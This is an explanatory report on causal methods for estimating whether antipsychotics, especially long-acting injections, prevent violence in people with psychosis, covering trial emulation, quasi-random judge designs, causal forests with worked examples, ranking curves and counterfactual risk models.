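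Ordinary studies most often go wrong in setting time zero, the start of follow-up. Suppose an injection has no effect, 2% of patients become violent each month, and anyone who becomes violent stops the course. If a researcher counts only patients who completed six monthly injections as treated, the treated group includes nobody who was violent in the first six months. The group's 12-month risk is 11%, compared with 22% among untreated patients, so the injection appears to halve the risk of violence. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. A trial emulation avoids it by making eligibility, the choice of treatment and the start of follow-up happen at the same time, as they do when a trial randomises someone.

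Szmulewicz and colleagues applied the method to 1,097 people with a recent first episode of psychosis at clinics in North America and Spain. They included people aged 18 to 40 who had previously taken antipsychotics for less than six weeks, and compared six treatments, each with a stated dose range. They followed patients for up to a year from the start of treatment. They started a new emulated trial every week from 2010 to 2022, so patients who became eligible again could re-enter, and weighted patients to adjust for differences in symptoms, substance use, housing and other factors.

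The protocol distinguished two estimands. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned a treatment, whether or not people keep to it. The per-protocol effect is the effect there would be if everybody kept to their assigned treatment, and estimating it requires further adjustment for the reasons people stop.

### A protocol for violence after discharge

For this report's running example, the protocol below compares long-acting injections with tablets, because patients who leave hospital on no antipsychotic are few and unusual. Evidence comparing the two is limited. In the 2014 study, violent crime was 40% lower during periods on injections and 47% lower during periods on tablets, each compared with periods off that form of treatment. Sitter and colleagues found no significant difference between injections and tablets in forensic care, where supervision makes it harder to miss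 tablets.

| Part | Trial one would like to run | Emulation in records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with schizophrenia leaving a psychiatric hospital for the community on antipsychotic tablets, with no injection in the past six months | The same, with at least a year of earlier records |
| Strategies | (1) Start a monthly injection of a named drug and dose within 14 days, and continue it. (2) Stay on tablets, with no injection unless the patient relapses | The same, using dates of injections and collected prescriptions |
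| Assignment | Random | Assumed random among patients with the same past violence, symptoms, substance use, insight, earlier adherence, legal status, hospital and year |
| Time zero | Day of discharge | Day of discharge; each eligible discharge starts a new trial |
| Outcome | First violent act against another person, including those in hospital after readmission | Police and clinical records, dated by the act, with interviews of a random sample in each group to estimate what the records miss |
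| Follow-up | 12 months, or until violence, death or emigration; readmission does not end it | The same |
| Estimand | Difference in 12-month risk, by intention to treat and per protocol, with readmissions reported alongside | The same, with weights for treatment choice, and for stopping in the per-protocol analysis |

With a 14-day window, a patient who is violent on day five without having had an injection was following both strategies, so the patient cannot be assigned to only one. The usual solution is to enter a copy of each patient under each strategy and remove a copy when the patient departs from its strategy. The remaining copies get more weight, to represent similar ones that were removed. The violent act on day five counts in both groups. Because every patient starts in both groups, the emulation estimates the per-protocol effect more naturally than the intention-to-treat effect,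 which would require grouping patients by what they had started on the day of discharge.

Finding the data is harder. Clinical cohorts record symptoms and insight but are small. With 1,000 patients, half in each group, and a yearly risk of 4%, the confidence interval for the difference would extend about 2.4 points either way, so a fall from 4% to 2.4% could easily go undetected. National registers include enough patients but don't record their insight or detailed symptoms. The protocol therefore needs clinical notes linked to police data across many services.

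A search found no trial emulations published in 2025 or 2026 with violence as the outcome. Emulations that studied antipsychotics have measured other outcomes. *Comparative cardiometabolic safety and effectiveness of aripiprazole* followed people for two years, and *Risk of major adverse cardiovascular events with aripiprazole* followed them for five. Both compared aripiprazole with olanzapine, quetiapine and risperidone.

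### Checking an emulation against a real trial

Researchers can test an emulation by copying a completed trial and comparing the results, which they call benchmarking. Szmulewicz and colleagues did this with EUFEST. The hazard ratio for stopping treatment, compared with older antipsychotics, was 0.32 in the emulation and 0.28 in the trial for olanzapine, and 0.41 and 0.52 for quetiapine. The results for use of additional antidepressants and mood stabilisers did not match.

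The NIMH Data Archive's *View Cohort* page summarises the same group's later emulation of EULAST, a European trial that compared switching to a long-acting injection with staying on tablets. Among 1,067 eligible patients, the emulation showed little effect of injections on the risk of hospital admission over 18 months, as did the trial.

The researchers next estimated the effect of injections on psychotic relapse, which the benchmark had not covered. Among 1,193 patients, the risk of relapse over three years was 7.0 percentage points lower with injections (interval 0.7–12.1). It was 15.5 points lower among patients who had relapsed before and 21.9 points lower among those who had previously missed medication, though the interval for that last group is wide (2.0–41.9).

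The agreement with EULAST is evidence that the cohort, the protocol and the adjustment can together give a sensible answer about admissions. It would be stronger evidence if the trial had found a large effect, because a small study with imprecise estimates will often find little effect too. Two biases could also have cancelled each other out.

The EULAST comparison is less informative about violence than about admissions. The confounders that matter for assault, such as past convictions, antisocial traits and stimulant use, may matter less for admission, so a cohort can record enough of them to estimate the effect on admission but too few to estimate the effect on violence. Violence is also recorded unevenly when staff see one treatment group more often than the other, a problem that admissions largely avoid. A developer using the protocol above could still repeat the EULAST comparison as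 a first check. If the estimate for admissions failed that check, there would be little reason to trust the estimate for violence.

### When chance decides who gets treatment

Administrative arrangements sometimes assign treatment almost at random. Nesbit (2023), in *The Role of Mandated Mental Health Treatment in the Criminal Justice System*, studied people on probation in North Carolina, where judges rotate between courts. Some judges order mental health treatment more often than others, so similar defendants had different chances of treatment depending on the judge. The treatment was typically an assessment and weekly therapy, sometimes with a referral for medication.

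The calculation divides the difference in reoffending rates between judges by the difference in how often they order treatment. Suppose one judge orders it for 20% of defendants and another for 10%, and 33.0% of the first judge's defendants reoffend, compared with 34.2% of the second's. If the judges differ in no other way that affects reoffending, the 1.2-point gap must come from the extra 10% of defendants who received treatment. The effect on them is −1.2 / 0.10 = −12 percentage points.

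Nesbit estimated that court-ordered treatment reduced reoffending within three years by 12.1 percentage points, or 36% of the average. The reduction was still about 11 points after five years, although probation lasted only about six months on average. Violent crime also fell. An ordinary regression gave an effect less than half as large, as one would expect if judges order treatment for people at higher risk. The court data contained no information on mental illness, so adjustment could not have removed that bias.

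The method replaces the usual assumption about confounders with other assumptions. The judge must affect reoffending only through the treatment order. This is doubtful where judges also choose the sentence, so Nesbit used cases in which state rules fixed the type of sentence, and separated out the effect of orders for addiction treatment. If one judge orders treatment more often than another, the first must also be at least as likely to order it for any given defendant. Nesbit relaxed this assumption by comparing judges within types of offence. The estimate describes only people whose treatment depended on the judge, so it does not apply to those whom every judge would have sent for treatment, who are probably the most ill. Many of those on probation also had no psychiatric diagnosis.

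Psychiatry could use the same idea where a rota decides which consultant admits a patient and some consultants prescribe injections more often than others. This would work only if the consultants did not differ in anything else that affects violence, such as how soon they discharge patients. The sample would also need to be very large, because if prescribing differs by ten percentage points between two consultants, the difference in violence between their patients is divided by 0.10, which multiplies any chance error in it by ten.

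### What each design assumes

| Design | What it deals with | What it still assumes | Whom the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | All differences at the start, apart from chance | Few dropouts, and equal recording of violence in each arm | People who agreed to take part |
| Within-individual comparison | Stable differences between people, measured or not | Nothing unmeasured changes along with treatment; violence does not alter later treatment; the drug's effect ends when treatment does | People who switched treatment and were violent |
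| Target trial emulation | Immortal time and other errors of design | The records contain every important confounder, and similar patients received each option | Eligible patients in the records |
| Quasi-random assignment | Confounding, measured or not | Whoever assigns treatment affects the outcome in no other way, and differs from colleagues in a consistent direction | People whose treatment depended on who decided |

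Agreement between studies is stronger evidence when the studies have different weaknesses. The Swedish and Danish register studies share a design, similar data and several researchers, so a factor such as unrecorded drug use could bias them all in the same direction. Their similar results are closer to one strong finding than to five independent ones. The placebo trials are small and measured milder aggression, but changes in drug use over time cannot bias them in this way. They also found less aggression on antipsychotics, so it is reasonable to believe that these drugs prevent some violence in people with schizophrenia. The size of the reduction is much less certain, and the trials provide no comparable support for an effect in people with personality disorders.

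## Finding who benefits: causal forests

Antipsychotics probably prevent some violence on average, but a service with fewer places than patients must also decide whom to treat first. Giving priority to the patients at highest risk is right only if treatment also helps them most. A causal forest is an algorithm that estimates how much a treatment helps different kinds of patient.

### Ranking patients by risk or by benefit

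Suppose a treatment programme has 100 places and 300 patients could use them. The patients fall into three groups of 100.

| Group | Risk of violence without the programme | Risk with it | Patients whose violence 100 places would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35% | 34% | 1 |
| Second | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Third | 5% | 4% | 1 |

A perfectly accurate risk model ranks the first group at the top. Giving that group all the places prevents violence by one patient, whereas giving them to the second group prevents violence by 15. The first group might be men whose violence comes mainly from something the programme doesn't treat. With 200 places, ranking by risk or by benefit would select both groups, so the choice matters most when places are scarce.

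Ranking by risk loses little if treatment lowers everyone's risk by about the same proportion. Risk is also easier to estimate. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* that developers may have far more data for building a risk score than for estimating treatment effects. A benefit model is therefore worth building only if it ranks patients better than a risk model does.

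### How the algorithm works

A decision tree divides patients into small groups, called leaves, by asking a series of questions about their features. An ordinary random forest averages many trees whose questions separate patients with different outcomes. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, adapted the method so that the questions separate patients with different treatment effects. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, then made it more robust to confounding, and their version is available in a free software package called grf. It works as follows:

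1. Train one ordinary forest to predict the outcome from the features, m(X), and another to predict the chance of treatment, e(X). Predict each patient's values using only trees that did not train on that patient.
2. Subtract the predictions from what actually happened. This gives the residuals Ỹ = Y − m(X) and Ã = A − e(X).
3. Draw a random subsample of the patients and divide it into two halves.
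4. Grow a tree with the first half, splitting the patients wherever the estimated treatment effect differs most between the two sides.
5. Sort the second half into the leaves of the finished tree.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 to grow a large number of trees, such as 2,000.
7. For a new patient, give each past patient a weight that reflects how often the two share a leaf, and estimate the effect from the weighted patients.
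8. Calculate a confidence interval from how much the estimates vary between sets of trees grown on different halves of the data.

#### Where the trees split

To compare possible splits in step 4, the algorithm gives each one a score:

score = (n₁ × n₂ / n²) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients on the two sides of the split, n is their total, and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the estimated effects on each side. The first part of the score is larger when the split is more even, and the second is larger when the effects differ more.

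In the example above, separating the second group from the other two scores 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.14² = 0.0044. Separating either of the other groups scores 0.0011, because the remaining two have an average effect of 8 points. The causal tree therefore first separates the patients who benefit. An ordinary prediction tree would first separate the third group, whose outcomes differ most from everyone else's.

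For each set of patients to be split, Athey and colleagues calculate once roughly how much each patient raises or lowers the estimated effect. An ordinary tree algorithm then uses those numbers to choose the split. This is faster than re-estimating the effect for every possible split.

#### Why the trees use separate data for splits and estimates

Wager and Athey call a tree "honest" if it uses each patient's outcome either to place the splits or to estimate the effects, but not both. Without this rule, a tree would tend to exaggerate how much the treatment effect differs between groups of patients.

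Suppose a treatment has no effect on anyone. A dataset contains 1,000 patients with a 10% risk of violence, half of them treated, and 20 unrelated yes-or-no features that each divide the patients in half. For each feature, the estimated effects in the two halves will differ by chance, with a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The tree will split on the feature with the largest difference, which will exceed 8 points about half the time. If the tree then estimated the effects from the same patients, the treatment would appear to help one half and harm the other. Estimates from different patients would on average show no difference.

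The software divides the patients again for each tree, so a patient helps to place splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others. But each tree still has less data to learn from. If a tree draws 500 of the 1,000 patients, it uses 250 to place the splits and 250 to estimate effects, and only about 25 in each half have been violent.

#### The estimate for one kind of patient

The weight of past patient i for a new patient with features x is

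αᵢ(x) = (1/B) × Σ_b [1 / size of x's leaf in tree b, if patient i is in that leaf; otherwise 0]

where B is the number of trees. If there were only two trees, and a past patient shared a leaf of four people with x in one tree but not in the other, that patient's weight would be (1/4 + 0) / 2 = 1/8. The estimated effect, in the form given by Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, is:

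τ̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × Ỹᵢ × Ãᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × Ãᵢ²

For example, a leaf might contain 80 severely ill patients from the earlier injection example, all weighted equally. Nine of the 60 who had the injection became violent (15%), as did six of the 20 who did not have it (30%). The predicted chance of treatment is 60/80 = 0.75, and the predicted risk of violence is 15/80 = 0.1875.

| Patients | Number | Ỹ | Ã | Sum of Ỹ × Ã | Sum of Ã² |
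|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, violent | 9 | 0.8125 | 0.25 | 1.83 | 0.56 |
| Injection, not violent | 51 | −0.1875 | 0.25 | −2.39 | 3.19 |
| No injection, violent | 6 | 0.8125 | −0.75 | −3.66 | 3.38 |
| No injection, not violent | 14 | −0.1875 | −0.75 | 1.97 | 7.88 |
| Total | 80 | | | −2.25 | 15.00 |

The estimate is −2.25 / 15 = −0.15, a reduction of 15 percentage points. Subtracting 30% from 15% gives the same answer because everyone in this leaf had the same chance of treatment.

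The residuals matter when a leaf mixes different kinds of patient. Suppose the tree has not yet separated these 80 patients from 120 less ill ones, 10% of whom had the injection. The risk of violence for the less ill patients is 4% with the injection and 5% without. Without adjustment, violence in this mixed leaf is 4.3 points more common among treated patients than untreated ones. The formula gives a reduction of 9.1 points, provided that the record includes severity and the first two forests have learned its influence. The true average reduction in the leaf is 6.6 points. The formula gives a larger figure because it gives more weight to patients whose treatment was harder to predict, in this case the severely ill.

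Athey and colleagues tested this step in simulations. When treatment was confounded and its effect varied, using residuals reduced the mean squared error of the forest's estimates by half to two thirds. Without confounding, it made almost no difference.

#### Choosing features and allowing for hospitals

The first two forests need every confounder, but the causal forest needs only the features that might change the treatment's effect. Athey and Wager therefore train a trial forest on all the features, then a final one on the features the trial forest often split on. This helps when the data are weak, as they usually are for violence.

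Patients from the same hospital share staff and policies, so they are not independent. If a model is to be used in new hospitals, each tree should be trained on a random sample of patients from a random set of hospitals. The estimate for any patient should come only from trees trained without anyone from that patient's hospital. Athey and Wager did this for pupils within schools.

#### Confidence intervals and other methods

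To calculate the intervals, Athey and colleagues grow the trees in small sets, each set using one random half of the patients. If the estimates vary widely between sets, the overall estimate depends heavily on which patients happened to be in the data. The calculation subtracts the variation that arises only because each set contains few trees. The intervals are valid in large samples if, among other conditions, the outcomes and the chance of treatment change smoothly with the patients' features.

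The confidence intervals can be very wide. For the 80 patients in the leaf from the worked example, an ordinary 95% interval around the 15-point reduction runs from a 37-point reduction to a 7-point increase.

Other methods can estimate the same effects. The simplest trains one risk model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, then subtracts one prediction from the other. Bayesian additive regression trees combine many small trees in a single statistical model. Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2025), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, suggest trying several methods and comparing them on patients left out of the training data.

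### When doctors can see who will benefit

A causal forest still requires exchangeability and positivity, so a missing confounder biases its estimates as it would those of an ordinary regression. A less obvious problem arises if doctors use information missing from the record to tell which patients will benefit.

Suppose a group of patients have identical records, and each has a 30% risk of violence without the injection. The injection lowers the risk to 10% in half of them and does nothing for the rest. Doctors recognise the first half, perhaps because those patients did well on a similar drug years ago, and treat only them. The data then show a 10% risk among treated patients and 30% among untreated ones, so the forest estimates a 20-point benefit for anyone with this record. That is right for the patients already on the injection, but extending it to the untreated patients would prevent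 no violence.

*Assessing the properties of patient-specific treatment effect estimates from causal forest algorithms* (2024) tested causal forests on eleven simulated populations. All had the same spread of treatment effects but differed in how much those effects influenced the choice of treatment. The forest performed well when the effects had no influence on that choice. Otherwise, its estimates were right only for treated patients and, on average, too high for untreated ones. The paper advises researchers to work out why patients receive different treatments before estimating treatment effects.

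### Testing whether the differences are real

The forest's estimates will vary between patients even if the treatment works equally well for all of them. Researchers cannot check an estimate against the patient's true effect, because they observe only one of the two potential outcomes. They can check the estimates against average effects in groups of patients whose data were not used to build the forest.

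The simplest check is to sort these patients by predicted benefit, divide them into quarters and estimate the average effect in each quarter. If the forest's predictions reflect real differences in benefit, the effect should be larger in the top quarter than in the bottom one.

A calibration test uses all the estimates in a single regression:

Ỹ = β₁ × τ̄ × Ã + β₂ × (τ̂(X) − τ̄) × Ã + error

Here τ̄ is the average of the forest's estimates. The first term captures the average effect and the second captures how far each patient's estimate lies from τ̄. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), a field experiment on renewing student financial aid, used a similar test and explains that a slope (β₂) near 1 means the estimated differences are about the right size, while a slope near 0 means they are spurious. Suppose a forest predicts a 20-point reduction for half of the patients and no reduction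 for the rest, but the actual reductions are 12 and 8 points. β₂ is then 0.2, because the real difference of 4 points is a fifth of the predicted 20.

Athey and Wager applied both kinds of check to simulated data modelled on a school trial, with 10,391 pupils in 76 schools. For the first, they compared pupils whose estimated effects were above the median with those whose estimates were below it. The forest's estimates clearly varied from pupil to pupil, but neither check found significant differences in effect once Athey and Wager accounted for pupils being grouped in schools.

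#### Ranking curves

Yadlowsky and colleagues proposed a way to compare any two rankings of patients, whether they come from a causal forest, a risk score or a clinician's rule of thumb. The targeting operator characteristic, or TOC, shows how much more the top-ranked patients benefit than patients in general. Let the benefit be the reduction in risk, Y(0) − Y(1), and let u be the fraction of patients treated:

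TOC(u) = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | patient is in the top fraction u] − E[Y(0) − Y(1)]

A useful ranking has a TOC well above zero when u is small. The TOC always falls to zero at u = 1, when everybody gets treatment. The AUTOC summarises the TOC curve as the area under it, and the Qini coefficient does the same after multiplying each point by u. According to *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026), the AUTOC puts more emphasis on the highest-ranked patients.

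In the example with 100 places, the average benefit across all three groups is 5.7 percentage points. The table compares the two rankings in percentage points.

| Ranking | TOC, top third | TOC, top two thirds | AUTOC | Qini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By benefit | +9.3 | +2.3 | +5.1 | +1.6 |
| By risk | −4.7 | +2.3 | −1.3 | 0 |

Ranking by risk has a Qini coefficient of exactly zero, the same as choosing patients at random, because it puts one of the two groups that benefit little at the top and the other at the bottom. The AUTOC is negative because it gives more weight to the mistake at the top. A service with few places should therefore look at the AUTOC, or simply at the TOC for the share of patients it can treat.

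Nobody observes Y(0) − Y(1), so the calculation replaces it with a score that equals it on average. In a trial that treats half the patients, each violent untreated patient scores +2, each violent treated patient scores −2 and everyone else scores 0. If 100 of 200 patients receive treatment, and 15 of them become violent compared with 30 of the other 100, the average score is (60 − 30) / 200 = 0.15, which is the reduction in risk. In observational data, the score must also adjust for confounders.

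Yadlowsky and colleagues applied these curves to two large trials of blood pressure treatment, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, and found no significant evidence that the effect differed between patients. In a large marketing trial, they found clear differences in how customers responded to some advertising campaigns.

### The number of patients needed

Finding out who benefits takes far more data than finding out whether a treatment works. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from p₀ to p₁ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs in each arm:

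n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a fall from 15% to 10%, this comes to about 680 people. The trial needs four times as many to detect a difference of the same size between the effects in two halves of the patients. Each half's estimate has twice the variance because it uses half the patients, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

| What the trial should detect | People per arm |
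|---|---|
| A 5-point fall in risk, from 15% to 10% | 680 |
| An effect 5 points larger in one half of patients than the other (such as 7.5 against 2.5 points) | 2,700 |
| An effect 5 points larger in a quarter of patients than in the rest | 3,600 |
| An effect 2.5 points larger in one half than the other | 10,900 |

Violent convictions are rarer, so studying them takes larger samples. The trial described earlier, with 3,850 people per arm, would need about 15,400 per arm to detect a difference in effect between two halves of its participants as large as the overall effect it was designed to find.

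These figures apply when researchers choose one feature in advance, but a causal forest has to search through many features to find the right one and also measure its influence. In records of ordinary care, adjusting for confounders usually makes the estimates even less precise. If a forest is trained on a single hospital's patients, the differences it finds in the treatment's effect on violence will therefore probably be mostly due to chance.

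A developer with limited data can ask a narrower question, such as whether patients at higher risk without treatment benefit more from it. This requires only one ranking of patients, which the developer can fix before looking at any treatment effects, instead of searching for subgroups. The test still needs thousands of patients.

### Two programmes in Chicago

The randomised trials of who benefits from violence prevention studied young people and men in high-crime areas of Chicago, not psychiatric patients. In two trials of supported summer jobs, the economists Jonathan Davis and Sara Heller found that the offer of a job greatly reduced arrests for violent crime, even after the summer ended. They then used a causal forest to look for participants who benefited more than others. It identified a subgroup whose employment improved, but young people outside that subgroup also had fewer arrests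 for violence. If the city had chosen applicants by their expected gains in employment, it would have turned away people whose violence the jobs reduced. A forest trained on one outcome may therefore fail to identify who benefits on another.

*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial that compared ways of choosing participants. The programme, READI Chicago, offered men 18 months of subsidised work with group cognitive behavioural therapy. An algorithm referred men from police records according to their predicted risk of being arrested for gun violence or becoming a victim of it. Outreach workers referred men they knew in the neighbourhoods, and a third, smaller group came from jail or parole. The trial included 2,456 men, and within each group the researchers randomly chose half to be offered a place.

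The referrals reached men at very high risk. Over 20 months, the control group had 11.4 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men, 54 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. Men referred by the algorithm had a higher predicted risk of gun violence than men referred by outreach workers (14% against 9%), but in the control group their rates of gun violence did not differ significantly. The outreach workers evidently knew things that were not in police records.

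The programme did not significantly change the main outcome, an index of serious violence. Being offered the programme lowered the index by 0.029 standard deviations, and since 55% of the men took it up, the estimated effect on participants was 0.029 / 0.55 = 0.053 standard deviations (p = 0.21). Arrests for shootings and homicides were 64% lower among participants, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for testing several outcomes (p = 0.15).

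The effect differed significantly between the referral groups (p = 0.03). Among participants referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% (adjusted p = 0.02), and the number of times they were shot or killed fell by 45% (adjusted p = 0.06). In an exploratory analysis, violence fell only among the outreach referrals whom the algorithm also rated as high risk. Bhatt and colleagues (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024) suggest that combining human judgement with algorithms may choose participants better than using either alone.

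The group with the highest predicted risk was not the one that gained most, which is evidence that risk and benefit can diverge. The READI algorithm predicted only risk, so the result does not show that people predict benefit better than algorithms. Outreach workers were told to refer the men at highest risk, but programme staff often said they left out men who did not seem "ready". The researchers found that these choices predicted benefit only among men who also had a high predicted risk.

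The men referred by outreach workers may also have gained more because they took part more. Of those offered a place, 78% started the programme, compared with 37% of the men referred by the algorithm, whom staff found much harder to locate. The estimates for participants adjust for how many men started, but not for how much of the programme each man received. The comparison between referral groups was planned in advance and the difference was large, but the trial's main result was null, so the finding needs to be replicated.

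A psychiatric service could ask clinicians to record, before treatment starts, how much they expect each patient to benefit. Researchers could then use a TOC curve to compare the clinicians' ranking of patients with the rankings from a risk score and a causal forest.

### Causal forests in psychiatry

A PubMed search covering 2024 onwards found no causal forest study with violence by psychiatric patients as its outcome, although a single search can miss studies. Published studies have used the method for other outcomes.

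In the most detailed example, a tutorial, Sverdrup and colleagues examined whether some soldiers were more vulnerable to combat stress than others. They studied 2,542 American soldiers in combat roles in Afghanistan. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) developed in 96 of the 1,000 who had experienced high combat stress and in 36 of the other 1,542. After adjustment for 410 characteristics recorded before deployment, low stress was associated with a 6.3 percentage point lower risk of PTSD (standard error 1.0).

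The researchers trained a causal forest on 60% of the soldiers and tested it on the rest. High stress made almost no difference to the risk of PTSD in the quarter of the test group with the smallest predicted effect, but raised it substantially in the quarter with the largest. The AUTOC was 0.063 (standard error 0.028, p = 0.02). Protecting 500 soldiers chosen by the forest from high stress would prevent an estimated 90 cases of PTSD, and the army would have to protect about 1,300 soldiers chosen at random to prevent as many.

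The researchers then ranked the same soldiers by their predicted risk of PTSD under high stress. This ranking had an AUTOC of 0.065, about the same as the causal forest's. Ranking them by a single score, the sum of their symptoms in the 30 days before the survey, gave 0.068. Sverdrup and colleagues conclude that targeting by risk may be good enough for this purpose.

That is a fair conclusion for these soldiers, but the test was weak. If cases were spread evenly, the test group contained only about 53 people with PTSD, too few to distinguish the rankings unless they differed greatly. Soldiers with more symptoms beforehand were both more likely to develop PTSD and more affected by stress, so those at higher risk also stood to benefit more. That may not be true of violence, so the finding may not extend to it. A developer can still use the same comparison to check whether the forest ranks patients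 better than a simple score.

Sverdrup and colleagues also describe a study closer to the decisions psychiatric services make about dangerous patients. Earlier research had found no average effect of hospital admission on later suicidal behaviour among suicidal patients in emergency departments. In the study, Ross and colleagues (2023) found one subset of patients whom admission appeared to help and another whom it appeared to harm. Such differences could matter as much for violence. However, admission was not randomised, so confounding may explain some of the apparent harm.

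Researchers have also used causal forests to study influences on violence. Susukida, Amin-Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) applied one to psychosocial treatments for substance use disorders in *Application of Causal Forest Model to Examine Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*.

*Estimating the Heterogeneous Causal Effects of Parent–Child Relationships among Chinese Children* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) has the outcome closest to violence, oppositional defiant symptoms such as anger and arguing with adults. It used a causal forest on 423 schoolchildren to estimate how an improved relationship with their parents affected these symptoms. The reported effect was larger in children who had more symptoms at the start, a worse family atmosphere or more difficulty regulating their emotions.

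These results are weak evidence of causation. The "treatment" was a rise in the relationship score between two yearly surveys, and the outcome was the symptom score in the second survey, so the relationship could have improved because the child became less defiant. Parents supplied both scores, and one item on the relationship scale was "My child easily becomes angry at me". A calmer child would therefore score better on both scales, even if the relationship had no effect on the symptoms. A causal forest for violence would have the same weakness if its "treatment" were a fall in a patient's anger rating.

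## Building and validating predictions under a named treatment

A causal forest estimates how much a treatment changes a patient's risk. A team planning a discharge also needs the level of risk, because a fall from 40% to 30% and a fall from 12% to 2% call for different plans. Building a model to predict risk under each option involves much the same steps as emulating a trial. Validating the model is harder, because the records never contain the outcomes patients would have had under the other option.

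### From patient records to a 12-month risk

Suppose a developer wants a model to estimate a patient's risk of violence within 12 months of discharge under two strategies: starting the injection at discharge and continuing it, or never receiving it. They could build it as follows.

1. Set time zero at the day of discharge, and use only information recorded by then as predictors.
2. List the confounders, including those that arise during the year, such as returning symptoms. Separately, choose the predictors that clinicians will enter.
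3. Censor patients when they leave the strategy. For "never", follow-up ends when a patient starts the injection. For "always", it ends when a patient fails to start at discharge or stops later.
4. For each month, estimate the chance that a patient who is still following the strategy will stay on it, given everything recorded so far. Weight the patient by 1 divided by the product of these chances.
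5. Fit a model of violence to the weighted data, using the chosen predictors. A weighted logistic regression for each strategy would do.
6. For a new patient, report both absolute risks, the difference between them and the uncertainty in each.

The weights make up for the patients lost to censoring. Suppose that each month doctors start the injection in 5% of stable patients and 30% of those whose symptoms have returned. A man who is stable for two months and has symptoms in the third, but has not started the injection, gets a weight of 1 / (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70) = 1.58. An unweighted model would underestimate the risk without treatment.

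A model's predictors can differ from the confounders. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, show that the training data must include every confounder, but the finished model can use only a few of them, or other variables altogether. For example, a developer might adjust for a careful severity rating from a research cohort, then leave it out of the finished model because no clinic collects it.

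In the example of 1,000 patients leaving hospital, suppose the clinician enters only past violence, not severity, into the finished calculator. Past violence is present in 240 of the 400 severely ill patients and 120 of the 600 others, and once severity is known, it doesn't help predict later violence or treatment. Of these 360 patients, 168 did not have the injection, and about 23 of them (13.9%) became violent. A model fitted to untreated patients without weights would predict 13.9%. Weighting by severity, so that each untreated severely ill patient counts as four and each other untreated patient as 1.11, gives 78 violent patients out of 360, or 21.7%. That is the correct untreated risk for people with past violence, two thirds of whom are severely ill.

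Standardisation gives the same answer as weighting. The developer uses data from the untreated patients to fit a model that includes severity, predicts everybody's risk with it, and averages those predictions among people with past violence. Boyer and colleagues note that weighting is easier with ordinary software. They also warn against adding predictors that are colliders.

### Combining a risk model with a trial result

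A simpler method is to predict each patient's risk without treatment and multiply it by the relative effect found in randomised trials. In the 1,000-patient example, the injection lowers the overall risk from 15.0% to 8.4%, a risk ratio of 0.56. Applying this ratio to everyone gives a treated risk of 16.8% for the severely ill and 2.8% for the others, compared with true risks of 15% and 4%. Both errors are under two percentage points, and the severely ill are still predicted to benefit most.

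The starting risk must be the untreated one. If the developer multiplied the ordinary model's 18.75% by 0.56, the result would be 10.5%, which is far too low because three quarters of those patients were already on the injection. The developer can roughly undo this if the share treated is known. With a treated share of p and a risk ratio of RR:

untreated risk ≈ ordinary risk / (1 − p + p × RR)

For the severely ill, this gives 18.75% / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.56) = 28%, close to the true 30%. The calculation assumes that treated and untreated patients with the same predictors would have had the same risk without treatment.

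*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* calls a model of this kind a treatment offset model and sets out two requirements. The trial's effect must carry over to the clinic's patients, and it must be the effect among people with the same predictors. A trial's headline odds ratio instead compares the treated and untreated groups as a whole. Suppose half the patients on a very disturbed ward have an untreated risk of violence of 80% and half have 10%, and a drug multiplies everyone's odds of violence by 0.40. Their risks fall to 62% and 4%, and the ward's average falls from 45% to 33%, so a trial there would report an odds ratio of 0.60. A developer who put 0.60 into the model would predict a treated risk of 71% for the first group, nine points too high.

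Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) points out that the mismatch grows as the predictors get stronger, which is also when an offset model is most useful. The mismatch hardly matters for rare outcomes. With untreated risks of 8% and 1%, the trial's odds ratio would be 0.41. A developer predicting convictions can ignore it, but one predicting assaults on a ward should use a risk ratio or an odds ratio adjusted for the same predictors.

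Repeated assessment causes a different error. If a patient's symptoms improve on the injection, the model at the six-month review uses both his lower symptom score and the fact that he is on the injection, so it counts much of the benefit twice. The 2026 paper shows the same problem with blood pressure tablets in the records of 4 million British patients. Its simplest remedy is to keep using the last measurement taken before treatment began, which made the predictions consistent over time without harming discrimination. This assumes that the measurement would have stayed the same without treatment, which is doubtful for blood pressure over many years and even more doubtful for psychosis, in which symptoms come and go within months.

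The shorter route works best when the relative effect is about the same for everyone. In *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, Steyerberg and colleagues reanalysed data on clot-dissolving drugs. They found no significant variation in the relative effect across six predictors (p = 0.30), and differences in benefit came mainly from differences in starting risk. By contrast, van Klaveren and colleagues had to let the effect depend on the type of disease to predict the benefit of bypass surgery over stents. Surgery lowered the death rate in patients with three narrowed arteries (hazard ratio 0.66) but not in those with disease of the left main artery (1.17, interval 0.77–1.36). Their revised score was well calibrated for both benefit and deaths.

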